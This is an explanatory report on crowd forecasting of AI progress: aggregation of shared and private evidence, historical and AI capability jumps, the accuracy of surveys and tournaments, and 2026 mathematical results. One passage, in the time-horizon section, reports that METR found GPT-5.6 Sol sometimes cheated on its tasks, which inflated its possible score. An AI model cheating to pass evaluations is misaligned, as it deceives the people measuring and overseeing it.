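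(1 − w) × shared estimate + w × private estimate

where w is the precision of the private evidence as a share of the total. In the example, w is one half. A larger crowd averages out the errors in the private estimates, but not the error in the shared one. With 99 forecasters whose private estimates average 60, the mean is still 50, while the best estimate rises to 59.8.

In the model, some forecasters may also know only the shared information. If six of the nine forecasters know only the trend and the other three have private estimates that average 60, the mean is 43.3 and the median is 40, while the best estimate is 55. So the median can reflect none of the private evidence, even when that evidence points to a large gain.

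Rilling compared several methods on twelve sets of human judgments about subjects such as calories, grocery prices and basketball. In one set, people estimated how often biased coins landed heads. Everyone saw some of the same flips, and some people also saw flips of their own. The mean of their estimates was typically off by 12.8 percentage points, and the median by 14.5. The median did worse than the mean in ten of the twelve sets.

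In these experiments, people also guessed the average of the others' answers, which helps separate shared from private information. In all twelve sets, moving the mean away from those guesses would have made it more accurate, as we would expect if shared information kept the mean too moderate.

Satopää argues that the average gives private evidence too little weight, and disputes the common explanation that it simply counts shared information too many times. Changing the weights doesn't help, because giving any forecaster less weight reduces the influence of both the trend and that person's private evidence.

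The average can be corrected by moving it further from the trend. In the example, it is 10 points above the trend and should be 18, or 1.8 times as far. This is a form of extremizing, but it works only if the trend is the center. Extremizing from the middle of a 0 to 100 scale would leave the average at 50. The right distance also depends on how much of the private evidence is separate. If the nine forecasters relied on only three tests, with three people using each, the best estimate would be 55.

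Reliance on a shared trend can hide a slowdown just as easily. If the private estimates averaged 20, the mean forecast would be 30 and the best estimate 22. So this effect makes a crowd underpredict AI progress only when its members' private evidence suggests faster progress than the trend does.

The effect disappears if the forecasters share all their evidence. If they had all seen the same test, with a result of 60, their average of 50 would be correct. The effect also disappears if they share nothing, not even a starting estimate. Palley (2016), in *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, notes that a simple average is best when forecasts come from independent and identical sources.

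It is hard to justify moving forecasters' average outward without knowing what evidence they share. Song, Wang and Kong (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, looked for the rule with the smallest worst-case error when each forecaster reports only a median. They assumed that each extra forecaster's evidence adds no more than it would to a smaller group. The best rule keeps only 1/n of the average's distance from the middle of the possible range, where n is the number of forecasters. If nine people's medians average 80 on a scale of 0 to 100, the rule gives 53. But its worst-case guarantee is only about 1% better than always forecasting 50, so the result is weak evidence that a crowd's 80 should become 53 and mainly shows how little can be guaranteed from medians alone.

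## Does AI progress come in jumps?

Large jumps are rare in the history of technology, and the broadest index of AI capability shows at most one since 2022. The possible jump came in late 2024 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress since then has been faster than before but fairly steady. Scores on single tests have changed much more suddenly, partly because of how people measure performance.

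### Jumps in past technologies

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes AI Impacts' search for jumps in 38 technological trends, from the height of the tallest building to the price of books. The researchers extended each earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve, and measured each jump by how many years ahead of the extended trend it was.

AI Impacts found 88 technological jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, including 39 equal to a century or more. Many were in trends so noisy or sparse that a large departure wasn't surprising. Only ten events put a technology at least a century ahead of a clear trend. One was the first nuclear weapon. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, and in 1945 they reached about 4,500 times the power of TNT.

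Thirty-two percent of the trends contained at least one of these large, clear jumps. Grace treats this as an upper bound, because the project picked trends that people suspected of containing jumps and offered a bounty for suggestions. The average trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, clear jump in any year. Such jumps accounted for 1.4% of new data points and 14% of all progress.

The count also depends on which curve the researchers extend. The *Great Eastern*, a 19th-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they were following the accelerating curve that fits British warships of the time.

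Jumps often came with a change in the rate of progress. In 14 of the 15 trends where Grace found a sharp change of rate, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterward.

Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of even ten years. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a point from 2008 stands out for being four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, a celebrated image-recognition system, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

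### A change of pace in 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines nearly 40 AI tests into one score. As Epoch AI explains, models earn more credit for doing well on hard tests, and a test counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined whether this was a jump, a steeper slope or a smooth acceleration. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and compared their predictions for later models, mainly over the next six months. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on three of four measures. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Some smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data don't prove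 there was a break.

If there was a jump, it was small by AI Impacts' standards. In Epoch AI's data, the best model before the reasoning models was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 132 points in May 2024. OpenAI's o1 scored 142 that December. At the old rate, a 10-point gain would have taken 15 months. It took 7, so o1 was about 8 months ahead of the trend. The uncertainty range for o1's score is 140 to 144, and even at 140 it was four or five months ahead.

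The change of slope is clearer. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That gain of 12 points in ten months is close to the pace since 2024.

The faster pace may not apply to every kind of work. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and reward models for correct ones during training. The fourth measure, built from a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. But it might have missed a change, because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

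### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to find its 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so METR reports progress as a doubling time.

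That doubling time has shortened. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and saw no very large jumps. Some of the apparent speed depends on which tasks are used. When METR enlarged its task collection in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

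It is much harder to tell whether a single model made a leap. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the horizon rose from about 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. That gain is larger in hours than all earlier gains combined, but at the trend's doubling rate it amounts to about five and a half months of progress, which puts Opus 4.6 three months ahead of the trend. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from two months behind the trend to more than a year ahead.

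A scoring decision can make an even larger difference. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated on its tasks. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. If horizons double every 131 days, those estimates are about 20 months of progress apart.

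METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

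In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a work week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. Going from Opus 4.5's 5 hours to GPT-6 Astra's 40 takes three doublings, or about 11 months at that rate. GPT-6 Astra was topping Epoch's index ten months after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so this looks like fast, steady growth, although the two time horizons come from different sets of tasks.

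The update also included work that requires judgment, such as designing evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A steady trend in programming therefore doesn't show that AI is improving steadily at choosing research directions.

### FrontierMath's rise from 2% to 94%

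FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to 25%. Todd gives later scores of 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The log odds put these gains on a scale that doesn't compress changes near 0% or 100%.

| Date | Best score | Log odds |
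|---|---|---|
| Before o3 | 2% | −3.9 |
| December 2024 | 25% | −1.1 |
| End of 2025 | 40% | −0.4 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 2.8 |

The rise to 94% is by far the largest in percentage points, but the rise from 2% to 25% is nearly as large in log odds, and it came with a single announcement. If the log odds had risen steadily from late 2024 to September 2026, the score would have taken about nine months to reach 25%. So o3 is the best candidate for a jump on this test. But the same steady path would have reached about 50% by the end of 2025, when the actual score was 40%, so by then the score was no longer ahead of that path. A score of 2% also represents only a few solved problems, so the starting point is imprecise.

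Part of the later rise may come from changes to the test. Epoch AI first estimated that 7% of the problems had errors, but an audit in 2026 found errors in 42%. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across models after Epoch fixed the errors. GPT-5.4 Pro solved about half of the problems in the main set before the corrections, and Claude Fable 5 solved 87% on the corrected version. Both the model and the answer key changed, so the difference overstates the progress in mathematics.

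### Why steady progress can look sudden

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which covers the hardest problems, gives one point for a correct final answer and nothing for a nearly correct one. A small improvement in reliability at each step can therefore produce a large rise in score. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it solves the problem 12% of the time. At 95% per step it solves the problem 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time.

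A similar effect was central to an earlier debate about "emergent" abilities. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues used this term for abilities that small language models lacked and larger ones had. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed near zero as models grew, then climbed steeply. The next year, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the sudden climb often came from the scoring method. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size.

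The sudden climb still matters, since a sum with one wrong digit is useless to most people, but their reply suggests that partial credit could have warned forecasters it was coming. All-or-nothing scoring is a weaker explanation for the change of pace in 2024, because Epoch's index combines tests of many difficulties, which models pass at different times.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a related problem in METR's measure. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to grow from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model that improves steadily will seem to jump when its horizon is between 2 and 30 minutes.

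New tests also tend to exaggerate the pace of change. Their designers usually want problems that current models can't solve, so scores start near the bottom of the S-shaped curve and soon reach the steep part. Epoch AI finds that scores tend to reach the ceiling within one to three years.

Steady progress on one measure can also cause a jump on another when it crosses a threshold. Grace gives the example of the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Planes had been getting faster for years, but until then none could fly that far. An AI system could likewise get steadily better at each part of a job but have no effect on the job until it can do the last part.

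Finally, the public sees progress only when companies release models. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, and no later model has led for much more than three months, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, July 2026). At 15 points a year, the top score would rise by 15 points at once after a year's wait, and by about 4 after three months. AI Impacts' method wouldn't count either rise as a jump, because it subtracts the progress expected over the wait.

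### The mathematical results of 2026

AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Few people had expected this so soon. But a first solution shows only that AI crossed a threshold, which can happen without a jump in the underlying ability.

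The available measures of that ability suggest rapid growth without a comparable leap. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's index, 4 points above its general score, which is a lead of three or four months at the current pace. FrontierMath scores had also been rising steeply for months before the Navier–Stokes result.

Mathematicians' use of AI changed more abruptly. The share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, although only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. These figures reflect both better models and wider use, and perhaps a greater willingness to mention AI.

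A count of solved problems would be better evidence if the problems and the effort spent on them stayed the same. In September, Epoch introduced a test of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, each with a fixed budget. Successive models' scores on a test like this could show whether the ability to solve open problems is growing steadily.

### How often to expect a jump

The table shows how much the base rate depends on what counts as a jump.

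| Definition | Evidence | Rough chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| At least a century ahead of a clear trend | AI Impacts' 38 trends | 0.1% per trend |
| Several months ahead on a broad AI index | One possible case in about four years | 25%, but very uncertain |
| A gain of 20 points on one hard test | FrontierMath in 2024 and 2026, but not 2025 | More likely than not on a test like this |

Even the first row depends on how we count. Six models set records on Epoch's index in 2024, and six more did in 2025. If each had the same 1.4% chance of being a large jump as a new data point in AI Impacts' study, the yearly chance would be about 8% instead of 0.1%. Neither figure applies well to AI, because hardly any AI trend is old enough for us to say what a century of progress would be.

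The second row is the most useful for forecasting AI in general, but it relies on a single case that may not have been a jump. One event in four years is consistent with a true rate from less than once a century to more than once a year. A starting estimate of 10% to 25% a year seems reasonable. The lower end allows for the possibility that there was no jump in 2024.

A forecaster can predict a dramatic gain on a single test without expecting a jump. At FrontierMath's average pace in log odds from late 2024 to September 2026, a score would rise from 20% to about 90% in a year.

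## How accurate have crowd forecasts of AI progress been?

Since 2021, crowds have mostly underestimated AI test scores and AI revenue. The errors were large in 2022 and again in 2026, although a survey from around the start of 2025 came close on several tests. Crowds have also overestimated computing power, the number of research papers and public concern about AI.

The table lists the main forecasts that we can compare with results. XPT is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and LEAP is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, both described below. Unless otherwise noted, a percentage is the best score of any AI system on a test.

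| Forecasters | What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind, 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Video recognition, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Recognition of altered images, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Math Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Yes |
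| XPT experts, 2022 | Math Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% chance | Yes |
| AI Digest survey | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest survey | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey | Annualized revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
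| AI Digest survey | Americans who name technology as the top national problem, end of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | FrontierMath, 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Superforecasters | Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

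### The first forecasts of test scores

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Sixty to seventy people predicted the best AI score on each of four tests as of June 30 each year from 2022 to 2025. Each person gave a probability distribution, and Hypermind combined the distributions. Prizes averaged only about $80 per person for each test over the four years.

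MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. In June 2022 the best scores on both were above the crowd's 90% intervals. The video recognition score was slightly higher than the forecast. On the fourth test, which uses images altered to fool the AI, progress was slower than the crowd expected.

The crowd's forecast of 12.7% on MATH was too low, but it would have been too high if one result had come out a day later. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), a system called Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50% on the day the question resolved. That gain was 2.6 in log odds, nearly as large as the gain on FrontierMath when OpenAI announced o3.

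But bad timing doesn't explain the error in the crowd's longer forecast. The crowd expected a MATH score of 52% in June 2025, and AI almost reached that three years early. Samotsvety, a better-paid team, also expected slower progress, giving only about a 25% chance that the score would be above 50% in 2026.

Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty people could express on some questions, which may have made the intervals too narrow. This could explain why a result fell outside an interval, but not why the central forecast was so low.

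Forecasts for the following year had mixed accuracy. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below the medians that Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd had given in July 2022. The MMLU result was somewhat above Steinhardt's median but well within the expected range. Hypermind did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU again, even though its forecasts closed a month later than the others. In July its MMLU median was 72.5%, which Steinhardt called too low because combining two existing systems could be expected to give about 74%.

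### Open Philanthropy's review of Metaculus

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019. In 2023 it reviewed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by that June, comparing each result with Metaculus's combined forecast at the time the question closed. The deadlines ranged from six months to more than six years after the forecasts.

For each question, Open Philanthropy's review checked where the true value fell in the crowd's probability distribution. If the crowd didn't lean toward faster or slower progress, about half of the true values should be above its median and about a tenth above its 90th percentile. Across all 69 questions, the review found no evidence of a lean in either direction.

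The overall result hid errors in opposite directions. AI did better on tests than the crowd expected, while computing power and the number of research papers grew less than expected. Economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly lower than expected, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Whether this crowd underestimated AI progress therefore depends on what we count as progress.

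Test scores are probably the best of these measures for judging AI's abilities. One computing question concerned the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations rather than AI. The number of new papers over six months may depend heavily on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before or soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, so they provide little evidence of how well crowds forecast today's systems.

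The forecasts were not very informative. On Metaculus's version of the logarithmic score, higher is better, and giving every value in the allowed range equal probability scores zero. The crowd averaged 0.70 in this tournament, compared with 2.17 on all of the site's questions about quantities. About 30% of its forecasts scored zero or below. Scores did not improve with crowd size within the tournament's range of 25 to 100 forecasters, or worsen for forecasts further ahead.

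Open Philanthropy also examined an earlier set of AI questions from late 2019 and early 2020, answered by top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts. For the 23 yes/no questions that had resolved, the estimated calibration slope was about 2.1, so the combined forecasts may have been compressed. But with so few questions, the 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 6.9, which is consistent with anything from no compression to a great deal. The data showed no evidence that the forecasts leaned toward faster or slower progress.

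### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast threats to humanity and try to persuade each other. Its report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

Both groups gave low probabilities to the AI results that occurred. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives these figures:

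| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages. The percentages for the three tests are presumably the chances that AI would score at least as high as it did.

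The four outcomes weren't independent, because better language models can raise all the scores together. If they had been independent, all four would have happened about once in 32,000 tries by the superforecasters' probabilities and about once in 500 by the experts'. If they had been as closely linked as possible, all four would have happened as often as the least likely one, which is about once in 43 tries for the superforecasters and once in 12 for the experts. So there is strong evidence that the superforecasters expected too little progress, and weaker evidence that the experts did.

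Some superforecasters were slow to use information that was already public. Steinhardt reports that in the first round they gave only about a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, although Minerva reached 50% around the time they were forecasting. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps because more of them already knew about Minerva.

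Experts had an advantage on AI, but over all the tournament's resolved questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. Forecasters also sometimes overestimated technology. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024, superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

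The institute also compared the forecasts with two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. The median of their forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. This made the median perhaps slightly better than assuming no change, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

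These comparisons cover all the subjects in the tournament. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, where simple rules do well. The comparisons therefore don't show that extending trends would have predicted AI scores better. On MATH, a trend drawn through scores near 7% would not have predicted Minerva's score.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

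Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked people what AI would achieve by the end of the year. It received 421 responses. Epoch AI analyzed them with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*.

The respondents came mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Most had some experience in AI, though usually no more than five years. They expected much faster progress than most people do. Half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

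The respondents' median forecasts were close to the results on several tests. On RE-Bench, which measures performance on open-ended machine-learning problems and scores human experts at 1, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems, respondents expected 88%, which was 7 points too high.

Respondents underestimated progress on the other two practical tests. Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, and its best score rose by 47 points, while the median respondent had expected 27. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks such as copying slides, the best score rose by 48 points instead of the expected 36.

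Some of these scores are less precise than they look. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer models might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July, so the year-end score came from a partly different test.

The nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast was also partly luck. The median forecast before the announcement of o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, while the median afterward was about 10% above it. The overall median of 40% combined forecasts that were too low with others that were too high. People who answered after the announcement also started from OpenAI's figure of about 25% for o3, but the final result used Epoch AI's measurements, the highest of which was 18.7% for that model.

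Respondents could also give an interval that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Averaged over the seven questions about tests, revenue and public concern, 77% of the intervals contained the result. The share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. As a group, respondents were not wildly overconfident, even on questions where their median was wrong. But all the intervals for a question are checked against the same result, and seven results are too few to judge their calibration well.

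The error on revenue was the largest. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure explains only part of this gap. The survey gave $4.7 billion, while the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

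Respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%. The actual figure was 0.625%.

The survey also included yes/no forecasts about OpenAI's official assessments of its models' risks. At the time, OpenAI rated four kinds of risk as low, medium, high or critical.

| Risk | Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
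|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Will it rise from low to medium? | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Will it rise from medium to high? | 30% | Yes |
| Models acting autonomously | Will it rise from low to medium? | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Will it rise from medium to high? | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The average Brier score on the three questions with an answer was 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 that forecasting 50% each time would have given. Respondents were on the right side of 50% for two of the three, but the error in their 30% forecast on the other outweighed that gain. Three linked questions about one company's decisions can't establish whether such forecasts are generally too low or too close to 50%.

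### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began monthly surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel of 339 experts, which includes computer scientists, economists, and people from industry and policy organizations. On questions about quantities, each panelist gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The main result for each group is the median of its members' 50th-percentile forecasts.

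AI passed the panel's forecast for FrontierMath within about a year. The median expert expected a best score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Only 23% of the experts had a central forecast of at least 90% for 2030.

This forecasting error may look larger than it was, because the experts made their forecasts before Epoch AI corrected the test in June 2026. If models could get no credit on the 42% of problems that contained errors, the highest possible score before the correction would have been 58%. Some errors may have been harmless, so the true limit was probably higher. Still, we can't compare a 2025 forecast directly with a score on the corrected version.

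The panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert forecast in late 2025 was a score of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on December 20. Todd puts the best score by the end of 2025 at 53%.

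These scores are less precise than they look. A reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post that the problem set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem was worth almost 7 percentage points, so a forecast of 14% for 2026 meant about two solved problems. The previous top four models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon were closer, but they already look too low. The time horizon here is the length of task that a model is expected to complete 80% of the time. The best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours when a survey opened on April 20, 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, three days before the survey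 closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Here, extending the trend would probably have given a better forecast. In January, METR estimated that the 50% horizon was doubling every 131 days. If the 80% horizon grew at the same rate, it would rise from 1.5 hours in April to almost 6 hours by the end of December. The median expert's forecast implied a doubling only about every seven months.

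Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. The companies had already reached about $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

The median shows only part of what the panel believed. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Some panelists expected much faster progress than the median. On LiveCodeBench Pro, for example, a quarter of the superforecasters had a central forecast of at least 60% by 2030.

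Checking these forecasts before their deadlines skews the results, as it does for market contracts with distant deadlines. We can tell that a forecast was too low as soon as an AI system scores above it, but we can't tell that one was too high until the deadline. The panel did make large errors on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, but almost any panel would look too cautious if judged only by the forecasts that AI has already passed.

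### Todd's review in October 2026

Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts did better but still expected too little. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and advances they predicted in 6 months typically took 6 to 18 months.

Other forecasts don't always fit this ranking. Superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts did to the AI results in the 2022 tournament, but in the panel's spring 2026 survey they expected time horizons to grow faster than experts did. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

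The forecasters in Todd's review were too cautious about what AI could do and how much customers would pay for it, but most correctly expected it to have no large effect on economic output or employment by then.

Todd's review also includes forecasts about famous mathematical problems, where many people were far too cautious.

### Forecasts that were too fast: *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might become superhuman. Five people wrote it together, so it isn't a crowd forecast in the usual sense, but it is a useful contrast because they have generally found that reality moved more slowly than the scenario. They set the key events in 2027 because they considered it the most likely single year. Their median dates were later, so they thought reality was more likely than not to be slower than the scenario.

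In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the actual pace of progress with the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. Its overall estimate was that progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. With every prediction weighted equally, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%, but almost half of the predictions concerned computing power.

As in the AI Digest survey, the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. Revenue again grew faster than expected, with OpenAI's annualized revenue reaching about $20 billion at the end of the year, compared with a prediction of $18 billion.

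The gap narrowed in 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Revenue was far higher than in the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario had the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, a level the scenario didn't reach until five months later. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

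This result is much less certain than a test score or a revenue figure. METR said it would not be surprised if progress at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. At 1.3 times, the same 80% share would mean AI was raising the pace by only about a quarter. Lifland and colleagues published their calculation quickly and warn that it may contain errors, but think any errors are very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

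## What did forecasters expect before AI's mathematical results of 2026?

Most forecasters expected AI to take about another decade, and often much longer, to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics. AI solved two between September and November 2026. The typical forecast was far too late, but many forecasters had given AI a 20% to 40% chance of succeeding by about 2030. The results surprised people as much as a jump in ability would have, but they weren't necessarily jumps, because steady progress can also lead to a first proof.

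### The results and their dates

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. In July, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's Claude Fable 5 model settled the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939 (Fortune, 2026).

The two most famous results concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. Another of the problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, along with a formal version in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

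According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems on September 1. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, one of the researchers. The model found the Navier–Stokes proof in about 88 hours, but did not solve the Riemann hypothesis or P versus NP.

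On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof, 17 million lines of Lean code, with Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and proof were correct. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein separately checked the proof in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and found no errors in any of the 175,187 files.

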